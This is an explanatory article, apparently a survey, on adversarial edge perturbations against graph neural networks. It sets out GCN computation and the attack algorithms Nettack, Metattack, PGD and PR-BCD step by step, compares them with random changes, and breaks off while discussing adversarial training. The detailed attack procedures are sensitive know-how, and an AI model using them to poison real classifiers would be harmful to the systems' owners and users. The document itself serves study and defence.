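# Graph neural networks under edge perturbations: attacks, defences by label propagation, and the difficulty of sparse graphs

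## What does a graph neural network do, and what counts as perturbing its edges?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). The nodes might be papers linked by citations, members of a social network linked to their contacts, or goods in an online shop linked because customers tend to buy them together. A very common task is node classification, where the model predicts a class for every node, such as a paper's subject or a user's customer type, although only some nodes have known labels. GNNs are now used well beyond this task. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) covers twelve fields of use, including fraud detection and drug discovery.

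The usual test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers on seven topics. Each paper is a node, its features are 1,433 numbers that record its words, and the citations are the edges. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model the topics of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and measured how well it predicted the topics of 1,000 others. 140 papers are too few to learn what each word suggests about a topic, but citations help because papers mostly cite others on the same subject. This tendency is called homophily, and it is usually measured as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, which is 81% in Cora.

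How much the edges contribute depends on how many labels there are. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) compares Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) with an ordinary neural network that uses node features and ignores edges. On seven datasets with high homophily and 1% of the labels, the GCN averaged 72.57% accuracy and the ordinary network 46.52%. With 80% of the labels, the averages were closer, at 85.31% and 81.67%. On six datasets with low homophily, the GCN did worse than the ordinary network even with 80% of the labels, at 37.69% against 54.97%. Edges that join different classes therefore hurt a GCN, and anyone who can insert such edges has a way to make it fail.

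### One layer of a GCN

The edges enter the calculation through the adjacency matrix A, a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. Edges here have no direction, so A is symmetric. The sum of row i is the degree of node i, the number of edges it has. One layer of the GCN then computes

H′ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W )

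H holds the current representation of each node, one row of numbers per node; in the first layer it is the matrix of node features, X. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, shared by all nodes. Multiplying H by W mixes the numbers within each row but doesn't mix different nodes. Ã is A plus the identity matrix, which gives every node an edge to itself (a self-loop) so that its own features are included in the sum. D̃ is a matrix with the row sums of Ã (each node's degree plus one) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The function σ is applied to each number separately and is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. H′ is the new representation of every node.

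For a single node i with degree d_i, this is a weighted sum over the node itself and its neighbours. The weight on neighbour j is 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)). Kipf and Welling chose this scaling because a simpler version could make the numbers explode or vanish over many layers.

For example, suppose a graph has four papers. Paper 1 has edges to papers 2, 3 and 4, and papers 2 and 3 share an edge. The only feature is 1 if a paper contains the word "neural" and 0 if it does not, and W is the number 1. All the papers except paper 4 contain the word. Paper 4 has degree 1 and paper 1 has degree 3, so the new value of paper 4 is 0/2 from itself plus 1/√(2 × 4) from paper 1, or about 0.35. The new value of paper 1 is 1/4 from itself plus 1/√12 from each of papers 2 and 3 and nothing from paper 4, or about 0.83.

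| Paper | Neighbours | Degree | Feature | After one layer | After one layer, with edge 1–4 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Paper 4 has received some of the word's value from paper 1, the paper it is linked to. Deleting that edge removes this contribution. It also slightly changes the values for papers 2 and 3, even though their own edges stay the same, because their weights depend on the degree of paper 1.

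Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and convert the output of the second into class probabilities. The prediction for a paper then depends on everything within two links of it, so an edge can affect nodes it does not touch. Every 1 in A counts, whether or not the edge is genuine, with a weight that depends only on the degrees of the two nodes it joins.

### Kinds of perturbation

An edge perturbation adds or deletes edges, switching entries of A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of deliberate attacks of this kind on GNNs. It separates structure attacks, which change edges, such as by adding or removing fake friendships in a social network, from feature attacks, which change X.

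Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in when the attacker alters the graph. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then alters it before the model makes its predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as the more damaging of the two. That seems right for undefended models, though the difference can be modest. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks under common conditions. With a single changed edge, the strongest attack misled the models on an average of 27.76% of target nodes by evasion and 32.48% by poisoning, across three citation datasets and four undefended GNNs.

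Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a non-targeted attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set. A targeted attack is direct if it edits the target node itself. Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack if it edits only other nodes. In their example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and edits their links to change the classification of an account the fraudster cannot edit.

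Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, and Ngo and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and can train a substitute, use it to find damaging changes, and rely on those changes to work against the original model. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. Ngo and colleagues regard the white-box assumption as often unrealistic and work mainly with the gray-box one. An attacker may also know the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge to beat the defence is called adaptive.

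What keeps all of this from being trivial is the budget. An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph would always win, so experiments set a largest number of changes, Δ. For edges alone the rule is

Σ_(u<v) |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ

where A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack. The condition u < v makes the sum run over each pair of nodes once, so an added or deleted edge costs one unit.

Even a small budget for the whole graph can allow large changes around individual nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that 5% of the edges of Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, comes to 798 changes, while the average node has a degree of 5.68. An attacker can use those changes to replace entire neighbourhoods, and the original labels may then no longer be correct. Gosch and colleagues therefore limit the changes at each node as well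 as the total. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) also uses both limits, which it calls global and local budgets.

Edges also change without any attacker. *Robust Node Classification on Graphs* (Zhuang and Al Hasan, 2022), which introduces a defence called LInDT, covers three situations. The first is malicious, where an adversary chooses changes to cause errors. The second is careless, as when some users of a social network connect to many strangers to promote a business, without meaning to mislead a classifier. The third is accidental, where edges are missing because, for example, a user is new and has few contacts. *Enhancing the Resilience of Graph Neural Networks to Topological Perturbations* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division and describes the accidental case as links that disappear at random.

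These changes differ greatly in size, which is easy to overlook when their results appear in adjacent columns. To simulate carelessness, Zhuang and Al Hasan let 1% of the test nodes make up to 100 random connections each. On Cora, this can add about 1,900 edges to a graph that started with about 5,300. To simulate missing information, they delete 90% of the affected nodes' links and all of their features. A malicious attacker has the advantage of choosing which edges to change, but is often limited to a few per target. Ngo and colleagues allow one to five.

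### Test nodes inside or outside the training graph

Node classification experiments can be transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges, but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent during training. Tanis and colleagues give the example of predicting each researcher's main field in a co-authorship network. An inductive experiment might train on the network of 2000–2004 and test on that of 2005–2007. A transductive experiment would train on the network of the whole period and withhold the fields of the researchers in the test set.

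The choice between transductive and inductive settings can make a robustness figure meaningless. In a transductive setting with an evasion attack, the defender has the clean graph, including the test nodes, before the attacker changes anything. Gosch and colleagues prove that any GNN can then be made perfectly robust, by the usual measure, without losing accuracy. The model memorises the clean training graph and uses it in place of whatever graph arrives at test time. Attacks on the edges have no effect, but the model would also ignore legitimate new edges. Memorising the graph fails in the inductive setting because the stored graph contains nothing about nodes that were absent during training. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the three most common benchmarks, were designed for transductive learning, and much of the work on robustness adopted that setting along with the data. *EvA* (2025), a more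 recent paper on attacks, repeats the warning that the transductive setting gives a false sense of robustness.

Zügner and colleagues noted a related difficulty in 2018. A transductive model trains on the same graph it will classify, so any tampering with that graph is also in the training data. This makes poisoning the natural threat to transductive models. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) likewise associates poisoning chiefly with transductive learning, and evasion chiefly with inductive learning.

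### Five datasets, and what "sparse" means

Five datasets recur in this literature. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs. In Amazon Photo, the nodes are photographic products and the edges join products that customers buy together. In Coauthor, the nodes are computer scientists and the edges join those who have written papers together. The node counts, edge counts and homophily in the table below come from Zhuang and Al Hasan. Their earlier paper on a defence called GraphSS, *Defending Graph Convolutional Networks against Dynamic Graph Perturbations via Bayesian Self-supervision* (Zhuang and Al Hasan, 2022), uses the same five datasets but reports different average degrees, so the table gives both sets of degrees, averaged over test nodes.

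| Dataset | Nodes | Edges as listed | Average degree, GraphSS paper | Average degree, LInDT paper | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10,556 | 3.85 | 4.99 | 81.00% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 9,228 | 2.78 | 3.72 | 73.55% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 88,651 | 4.49 | 5.50 | 80.24% |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 287,326 | 32.32 | 32.77 | 82.72% |
| Coauthor | 18,333 | 327,576 | 10.01 | 10.01 | 80.81% |

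For the citation graphs, the edge column follows these papers in counting each undirected edge twice, because it fills two entries of the adjacency matrix. Kipf and Welling count each edge once and list 5,429 for Cora, 4,732 for Citeseer and 44,338 for Pubmed, roughly half the figures above. A budget stated as a percentage of edges is therefore ambiguous. For Cora, 5% is 264 changes when counting each edge once and 528 when counting it twice.

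Dividing the doubled edge count by the number of nodes should give the average degree. For the citation graphs this gives 3.90, 2.77 and 4.50, which agrees with the GraphSS paper. The LInDT figures are about one higher, probably because they include self-loops. For Amazon Photo and Coauthor the division gives 37.6 and 17.9, well above either degree column, so double counting alone doesn't explain those two edge totals. For these two graphs, the listed degrees are probably more reliable than the edge totals.

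In this literature, a graph is sparse if its nodes have few edges on average. The three citation graphs are sparse, but Amazon Photo is not. The word can also describe part of a graph. For example, He and colleagues aim their method at nodes with fewer than three connections, which most graphs have.

"Sparse" also has other meanings. A graph with many edges can still have few labels, as Amazon Photo does when Tanis and colleagues train on 1% of its labels; this is called label scarcity. Engineers also call a neural network sparse after pruning it, which removes entries of W to reduce the computation the model needs and does not change the graph. A programmer would call nearly every adjacency matrix sparse because most of its entries are zero. Even in Amazon Photo's matrix, fewer than 1 in 200 entries are nonzero.

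The fewer edges a node has, the more one false edge matters. If an attacker adds an edge to a Citeseer paper of average degree, the new neighbour makes up about a quarter of that paper's neighbours. For a typical product in Amazon Photo, it is one neighbour in 33.

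## How do chosen and random edge changes break predictions?

A toy classifier with two classes shows how many edge changes it takes to overturn one prediction. Each node has a score of +1 if its own features point to the first class and −1 if they point to the second. The classifier adds a node's score to its neighbours' scores, then predicts the first class if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative.

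If a node and its d neighbours each have a score of +1, their scores sum to d + 1. Adding an edge to a node with a score of −1 lowers the sum by 1, and so does deleting an edge to one of the original neighbours. After d + 1 such changes the sum is zero, so the attacker needs d + 2 to make it negative. That is 5 changes for a node with three neighbours and 32 for a node with thirty.

An attacker can't make the prediction wrong by deleting edges alone. Deleting all d edges leaves the node with its own score of +1, which still gives the right answer. At least two of the changes have to be additions.

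### Why a real GCN can fail sooner

The toy classifier counts every neighbour equally, but a GCN gives neighbour j of node i the weight 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), so a neighbour with few edges counts for more than one with many. An attacker can therefore give an added edge more weight by linking the target to a node of another class that has very few edges.

Suppose the target has three agreeing neighbours, each of degree 8. Its own score has a weight of 1/4 and each neighbour's score has a weight of 1/√(4 × 9), or 1/6, so the weighted sum is 0.75. The attacker then links the target to nodes that each have a score of −1 and one existing edge. After the first link, the new neighbour has a weight of 1/√(5 × 3), about 0.26, while each agreeing neighbour has a weight of only 1/√(5 × 9), about 0.15. The sum falls to 0.39 after the first link, 0.10 after the second and −0.13 after the third, so the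 attacker flips the prediction with three changes instead of five.

Attacks are also easier on real graphs because neighbourhoods are mixed and scores are not limited to +1 and −1. Some of the target's neighbours may already have scores of the opposite sign to its own. A paper full of words typical of another topic can have a score much larger in magnitude than an ordinary paper's, so a single link to it may be enough to change the prediction.

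| Target with three neighbours | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| Toy classifier, all neighbours agree | 5 |
| GCN weights, all neighbours agree | 3 |
| GCN weights, one neighbour already disagrees | 2 |
| GCN weights, all neighbours agree, added nodes have a score of −3 | 1 |

These figures are for one layer. A second layer gives the attacker more ways to change a prediction, because each added neighbour also brings in its own neighbours.

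Experiments also show that nodes differ in how many edge changes they withstand. When Ngo and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora after training, a single well-chosen edge changed the prediction for about 30% of target nodes. With five edges, the attacks changed the predictions for about 70% of target nodes on Cora and Citeseer.

### Nettack: choosing edges for one target

The attacker's practical problem is finding the right edges. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and trying every combination of even three changes is out of the question. Zügner and colleagues introduced an attack called Nettack that makes the search manageable by choosing one change at a time on a simplified model. It works as follows:

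1. Train a surrogate, a stand-in for the model under attack. Nettack uses a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between the layers, which reduces the class scores to Z = Â²XW. Here Â is the normalised adjacency matrix D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), and W combines the weights of both layers.
2. For the target v, whose class is c₀, compute the highest score of any other class minus the score of c₀. This difference is negative while the surrogate still predicts c₀ and positive once another class has overtaken it.
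3. List the permitted edge changes. In a direct attack, all of them touch the target.
4. Work out what the difference would be after each permitted change, and make the change that raises it most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 takes little computation because the ReLU has been removed. Edge changes don't affect the product XW, so only the target's row of Â² needs updating, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time. Nettack can also choose feature changes by the same kind of comparison.

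Step 4 calculates the exact effect of each change on the surrogate. Attacks in adversarial machine learning more often follow the gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change, but an edge can only change from 0 to 1 or back. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients often differed from the actual effects, sometimes even in sign. However, Nettack takes the best single change each time, so it can miss a pair of changes that would do more damage together.

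The list in step 3 leaves out changes that would make the tampering easy to spot. In many real networks, node degrees roughly follow a power law, with most nodes having low degrees and a few having very high ones. Nettack fits a power law to the degrees before and after each candidate change and rejects the change if a statistical test distinguishes the two graphs. The attack still succeeds even though the test's threshold is strict.

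In their main experiment, Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, and on two other graphs. In each of five random splits, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margin, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 chosen at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus 2, the same number that the toy classifier requires. A full GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly when trained on the original graph and 1% when trained on the graph altered by Nettack. When Nettack could edit only five random neighbours of the target, and not the target itself, the GCN classified 67% correctly.

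These results also show that the damage carries over to a different model, because the GCN trained on the altered graph is not the surrogate. The damage even carried over to DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the edges and uses no features. DeepWalk's share of correctly classified targets fell from 82% to 2%. Direct attacks still did significant damage when Nettack had access to only 10% of the graph, although attacks through neighbours needed about 75%.

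### Metattack: making training go wrong

Nettack holds its surrogate's weights fixed while it searches. This is an approximation for a poisoning attack, because the victim trains on the altered graph and ends up with different weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) takes this training into account. Its attack, which later papers call Metattack, aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph.

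The difficulty is that the problem has two levels. The attacker wants the graph with the highest error after training, but each candidate graph leads to its own trained weights. Metattack handles this by treating the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate, and measuring how the final error responds to it. In its strongest version, it goes through these steps:

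1. Train a surrogate on the known labels and use it to guess the labels of all other nodes. The attacker needs these guesses because the true test labels are hidden.
2. Start again from random weights θ₀ and train for T steps on the current graph, with θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α∇L_train(θ_t, A), where α is the learning rate and L_train the error on the labelled nodes.
3. Compute the loss of the trained model on the unlabelled nodes, using the guessed labels.
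4. Differentiate this loss with respect to every entry of A, going back through all T training steps. The result is the meta-gradient.
5. Change the one edge that the meta-gradient marks as most damaging. For pairs that already have an edge the sign is reversed, since the only possible change is a deletion.
6. Return to step 2 with the altered graph until the budget runs out.

Zügner and Günnemann's attack chooses each edge change by training a network for 100 steps and then computing gradients back through all of them. With a limit of about 400 edge changes, 5% of the number of edges in Cora-ML, the error of a newly trained GCN rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version of the attack that ignored how the weights respond to the graph raised the error to only 17.2%, so most of the damage comes from accounting for that response. On Citeseer, the full attack raised the error from 28.5% to 34.6%, and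 the GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

Another experiment separated the harm caused by testing on an altered graph from the harm caused by training on one. After Metattack had altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the clean graph had 83% accuracy on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. A GCN trained on the altered graph had only about 50% accuracy, even when tested on the clean graph. This kind of poisoning works mainly by producing bad weights, so repairing the edges after training does not restore accuracy.

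### Gradient attacks on the whole graph

Metattack changes one edge at a time and never revisits earlier changes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead adjust all possible changes together in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. They assign every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1 for the probability of adding or removing that pair's edge. Because s can vary smoothly, ordinary gradient methods apply.

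In each round, the attack first moves every s in the direction that harms the classifier most, then projects the numbers back into the budget. If they add up to more than Δ, it subtracts the same amount from each and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, choosing the amount that makes the total exactly Δ. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). After 200 rounds, the attack draws 20 random sets of changes according to the probabilities and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

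On Cora with a budget of 5% of the edges, PGD raised the error of a fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0%. Metattack reached 22.7% in the same test, but the comparison favours PGD because Metattack is designed for a model that is trained after the edges change. Xu and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that allows for retraining. Against retrained models, it did slightly better than Metattack on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer.

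PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. On Pubmed, which has about 20,000 nodes, such an attack needs around 20 GB. For a graph of 2.4 million products, the adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes if stored in full.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of node pairs instead of all of them. In each round, it updates the probabilities in the block and projects them into the budget, as PGD does. It then replaces the pairs whose probability has fallen to zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block is still above zero, it also replaces the pairs with the lowest probabilities, so that at least half the block is always new. Later it stops drawing new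 pairs, fine-tunes the probabilities of those it has, and samples the final changes.

PR-BCD's memory use depends on the number of node pairs in its block. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used a block of one million pairs for an adaptive attack on one defence, on a citation graph with 169,000 nodes and about 14 billion pairs. PR-BCD never evaluates most of the possible edges, but many different edges do similar damage, so it doesn't need to find the best ones. On Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges, it cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while ordinary PGD cut it to 66.2%. On the graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores edges. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the same block method to poisoning.

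### Common losses waste the budget

An attack that follows gradients can't maximise the number of errors directly, because that number changes only in whole steps. Instead, it maximises a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy works badly when the attack's budget is small relative to the size of the graph.

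An attack that maximises cross-entropy tends to target nodes the model already misclassifies. Lowering the true class's score raises the loss at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's predicted probability for the true class. The value of 1 − p is 0.95 for a misclassified node with p = 0.05, but 0.45 for a node with p = 0.55, which the model only just gets right. Lowering the score further on the first node doesn't reduce accuracy. In a test on Pubmed with a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified, and the loss kept rising while accuracy hardly changed.

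The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, has a different fault. It ignores misclassified nodes and weights all the others equally, however confident the model is about them. In the worst case, the attack uses all its edge changes on nodes the model is confident about, without changing any of their predicted classes.

A good attack loss should concentrate on nodes whose predictions are close to changing. One option is to apply cross-entropy only to nodes that are still classified correctly. In a greedy attack on a GCN for Pubmed, this lowered accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did. But it hardly helped PGD, because once a node is misclassified, it stops contributing to the gradient. The projection step then shrinks the edge changes that flipped the node, and it flips back.

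Geisler and colleagues recommend the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, tanh(z_other − z_true), as the loss for PGD and PR-BCD, where z_true is the score of the true class and z_other is the highest score of any other class. Its slope is 1 when the two scores are equal, 0.42 when they differ by 1 and only 0.01 when they differ by 3. An attack using this loss therefore pushes a node just far enough past the decision boundary to keep it there, then turns to other nodes. A defence tested only against cross-entropy attacks on a large graph may look stronger than it is.

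### Where attacks place edges

Since homophily is what makes edges useful, attacks mostly work against it. Zügner and Günnemann sorted the changes that Metattack made to Cora-ML by type:

| Change | Nodes of the same class | Nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five changes are additions. The toy classifier suggests one reason, which is that a node in a sparse graph has only a few edges to delete but thousands of opposing nodes it could be linked to. Dutta Chowdhury, Ni and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling Adversarially Robust Graph Lottery Tickets* that PGD tended to link Citeseer papers whose words were very different. On Chameleon, a graph with low homophily, feature differences did not separate added edges from original ones, and the attack tended to link nodes in distant parts of the network.

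Linking different classes does not fully explain the damage Metattack does. The simple attack DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. Although DICE uses the true class of every node, which Metattack does not, it raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0% with the same 5% budget, compared with 24.5% for Metattack. Zügner and Günnemann looked for other features of the damaging edges and found only slight tendencies to involve low-degree nodes and to link nodes that had been far apart. They did not determine why these edges are so harmful.

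The damage from an edge change may depend partly on which nodes it touches. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues found that Metattack and PGD, when used for poisoning, make most of their changes around training nodes and far fewer around test nodes. This fits the experiment with swapped weights. The weights depend on a small set of labelled nodes, so a false edge next to one of them can affect predictions everywhere, while a false edge next to a test node affects only its neighbourhood. DICE spreads its changes over the whole graph, so most of them do little damage. In an evasion attack the weights are already fixed, so this reason for concentrating on training nodes doesn't apply.

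### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have not clearly replaced Nettack and PR-BCD. *TrustGLM* (2025), which tests models that combine graphs with large language models, still uses both for its edge attacks. Ngo and colleagues also included both among the seven attacks they compared in 2026. When attacks could change two to five edges on the three citation graphs, Nettack was the strongest in 36 of 48 evasion tests on undefended models.

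This seems to contradict Geisler and colleagues, who found PR-BCD slightly stronger than Nettack on single targets. The difference probably comes from what the attacker knows. Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on the victim model, while Ngo and colleagues ran it on a separate GCN and then applied the resulting edge changes to the victim. There, PR-BCD did well when the victim was also a GCN but lost its advantage on other kinds of network.

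The newest attack in the comparison was GOttack (2025), which selects nodes by the pattern of connections around them. When attacks could change only one edge against a GCN, GOttack had the highest success rate on Pubmed, at 35.87%, slightly above the 35.60% of FGA, an older gradient attack. On Cora and Citeseer, GOttack had a lower success rate than both Nettack and PR-BCD.

The ranking also depends heavily on the graph. On Squirrel, a graph with low homophily, Nettack misled a GCN on only 1.87% of targets with one edge, while PR-BCD misled it on 69.87%. On the citation graph with 169,000 nodes, only three of the seven attacks could finish within 120 hours. The best of them, SGA, saves time by searching a small area around the target. It misled a GCN on 36.67% of targets with one edge and 58.67% with five.

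Other attacks add entire nodes. An attacker who can't edit existing accounts may still be able to open new ones, choose their features and link them to others. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) trains a program by trial and error to do this without access to the model's parameters. The program's success rate rises as it is allowed to add more nodes or edges, then levels off. The most important component was guidance towards the typical features of each class, which narrows the search.

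### When the edges are random

Random edge changes often have a minor effect on predictions, while chosen changes can have a dramatic one (Günnemann, in the textbook *Graph Neural Networks*). A test in the LInDT paper by Zhuang and Al Hasan seems to show the opposite. When 1% of the test nodes made up to 100 random links each, to represent careless users, a GCN's accuracy on Cora's test nodes fell from 79.64% to 46.57%. Correcting the predicted labels afterwards can recover much of the loss.

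The scale of the test explains part of this. About 1,896 of Cora's papers are test nodes, so 19 papers make all the new links. They can add about 1,900 edges to the original 5,278, an increase of 36%, which is about seven times the 5% budget common in tests of deliberate attacks. If the new links are spread evenly, about half of all papers receive at least one.

The links are also unusually concentrated, turning the 19 papers into hubs with more than 100 neighbours each. The GCN's weights seem to protect against this, because a neighbour with many edges counts for little. For example, if a paper has degree 5 after gaining a link to a hub of degree 104, and its other neighbours have degree 4, then in one layer the hub has a weight of 1/√(6 × 105), about 0.04, while each ordinary neighbour has about 0.18.

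The second layer undoes this protection, because the paper now also receives something from each of the hub's 104 neighbours. Each contributes only about 0.0017, but together they contribute 0.18, the same total that an ordinary neighbour passes on from itself and its four neighbours. The hub's own text hardly matters, but a link to it gives a blend of about a hundred random papers as much weight as a genuine neighbour. Zhuang and Al Hasan attribute the harm from such links to over-smoothing, in which a GNN mixes nodes so thoroughly that their representations become alike.

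This probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When Xu and colleagues let PGD change 20% of Cora's edges, the error rose by 22 percentage points. In the LInDT test, random links amounting to at most 36% of the edges lowered accuracy by 33 points, which is nearly as much damage per edge as a deliberate attack. On Pubmed, the GCN classified only 25.13% of the studied nodes correctly after random links were added, although uniform guessing among three classes would give 33%. Its predictions were also very confident, with an average uncertainty of 3.59% on a scale where 100% means that all classes look equally likely. Blurred information alone should have made the model less confident, so it was probably assigning most nodes to the same few classes.

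Zhuang and Al Hasan also trained their GCN with 10% of the training labels deliberately wrong, which may have made it more fragile. The 46.57% figure is best read as the result of a severe test with a few very active nodes, and it is weak evidence of what scattered random errors would do.

### Random and chosen changes at equal budget

A fair comparison gives chosen and random changes the same budget. In the toy classifier, take a node with three agreeing neighbours and allow five changes. An attacker who chooses the changes always succeeds. If five edges are added to random nodes, and half of all nodes have a score of −1, the prediction flips only if all five new neighbours disagree, which has a probability of 1 in 32. On average, random additions cancel out. Random deletion never flips the prediction, because the node's own score remains even when its three edges are gone.

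No experiment described here compares a deliberate attack with purely random additions and deletions at the same budget. The closest comparisons use random changes restricted by class. The random attack of Zügner and colleagues adds edges from the target to random nodes of other classes. The other two experiments use DICE, which randomly adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them. Completely random changes should do less harm than either of these attacks.

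| Experiment | Budget | Correct, no attack | Correct, random between classes or DICE | Correct, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues, GCN on Cora-ML, Nettack | Degree + 2 per target | 90% | 61% | 1% |
| Zügner and colleagues, DeepWalk on Cora-ML, Nettack | Degree + 2 per target | 82% | 46% | 2% |
| Zügner and Günnemann, GCN on Cora-ML, Metattack | 5% of edges | 83.4% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
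| Xu and colleagues, GCN on Cora, PGD | 5% of edges | 81.8% | 81.1% | 72.0% |

In the first row, Nettack could also use its budget to change features, so not all of its advantage comes from choosing better edges. DeepWalk uses only edges, so its row doesn't have this problem. The gap between random and chosen changes there is still large, at 44 points compared with 60 in the first row. Over the whole graph, PGD lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, 14 times as much as DICE's 0.7.

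In the first row, 61% of targets stay correct because the random attack spreads the new neighbours over Cora-ML's six other classes, and no single wrong class is common enough among the neighbours to change the prediction. The toy classifier would be wrong every time, since the budget is the target's degree plus 2 and every new neighbour belongs to another class. Nettack can make all its additions favour the same wrong class. On a graph of political blogs with only two classes, all the new neighbours belong to the same wrong class, and the same random attack left only 36% of the targets correct.

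Random deletion does less harm because it removes helpful and unhelpful edges in proportion. Most of the edges it removes from a homophilous graph are helpful, but it adds no false evidence, and the neighbours that remain still indicate the right class on average. Even in the LInDT test that deletes 90% of the affected nodes' links and all of their features, the GCN kept an accuracy of 71.73% on Cora.

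## Does training on attacked graphs make a classifier robust?

Adversarial training attacks a model during training, so that its weights come to suit altered graphs as well as clean ones. It is one of the few defences that have held up for image classifiers, and researchers soon tried it on graphs. The method needs a clean graph to train on, so it is a defence against evasion attacks. Gosch and colleagues write the objective as

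min_θ max_(G̃ ∈ B(G)) Σ_(i=1…m) ℓ(f_θ(G̃)_i, y_i)

G is the clean training graph, and B(G) is the set of graphs an attacker could make from it within the budget. The model with weights θ makes the prediction f_θ(G̃)_i for node i, whose label is y_i, and ℓ measures the error. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the most damaging graph, and the defender solves the outer minimum to find weights that keep the error low even on that graph.

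Nobody can search all the graphs in B(G), so training alternates between the two problems. Gosch and colleagues run each round as follows:

1. Attack the current model on the clean training graph with 20 steps of a gradient attack such as PR-BCD, usually with a budget of 20% of the edges.
2. Convert the result into a definite set of added and deleted edges.
3. Compute the error on the attacked graph and move the weights one step to reduce it.
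4. Attack the validation nodes, which are labelled nodes kept out of training, and save the weights if they have the lowest error so far.
5. Discard the attacked graph and return to step 1.

Each round needs a new attack because edges that harm the classifier with one set of weights may not harm it with the next. The first ten rounds use no attack, to keep training stable.

### What makes graphs harder than images

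Unlike a pixel, an edge can't change slightly, so the training attack has to round its fractional changes and may end up far from the worst graph. *EvA* gives an example in which two edge changes each lower the model's error alone but raise it together. A gradient measures the effect of each change separately, so an attack that relies on it misses this pair.

An image classifier handles each image separately, so the attack can alter every training image up to the full budget. In a graph, all nodes share one budget, and each edge affects nodes several edges away. The attack can therefore use its budget on some nodes and leave others nearly untouched.

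It is also hard to tell whether the original label is still right after an attack. A person can look at an altered photograph and confirm that it still shows a cat, but can't confirm a paper's label by looking at its altered citations. If the attack replaces most of a paper's neighbours, training teaches the model to predict a label that the edges no longer support.

### Early results

Zhuang and Al Hasan included a simple form of adversarial training among the rivals to GraphSS, their own defence based on Bayesian label inference. For a GCN, it recovered little of the lost accuracy on four of the five datasets:

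| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, after adversarial training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.46% | 17.01% | 25.64% | 13% |
| Citeseer | 69.95% | 35.42% | 37.66% | 6% |
| Pubmed | 81.83% | 41.49% | 44.06% | 6% |
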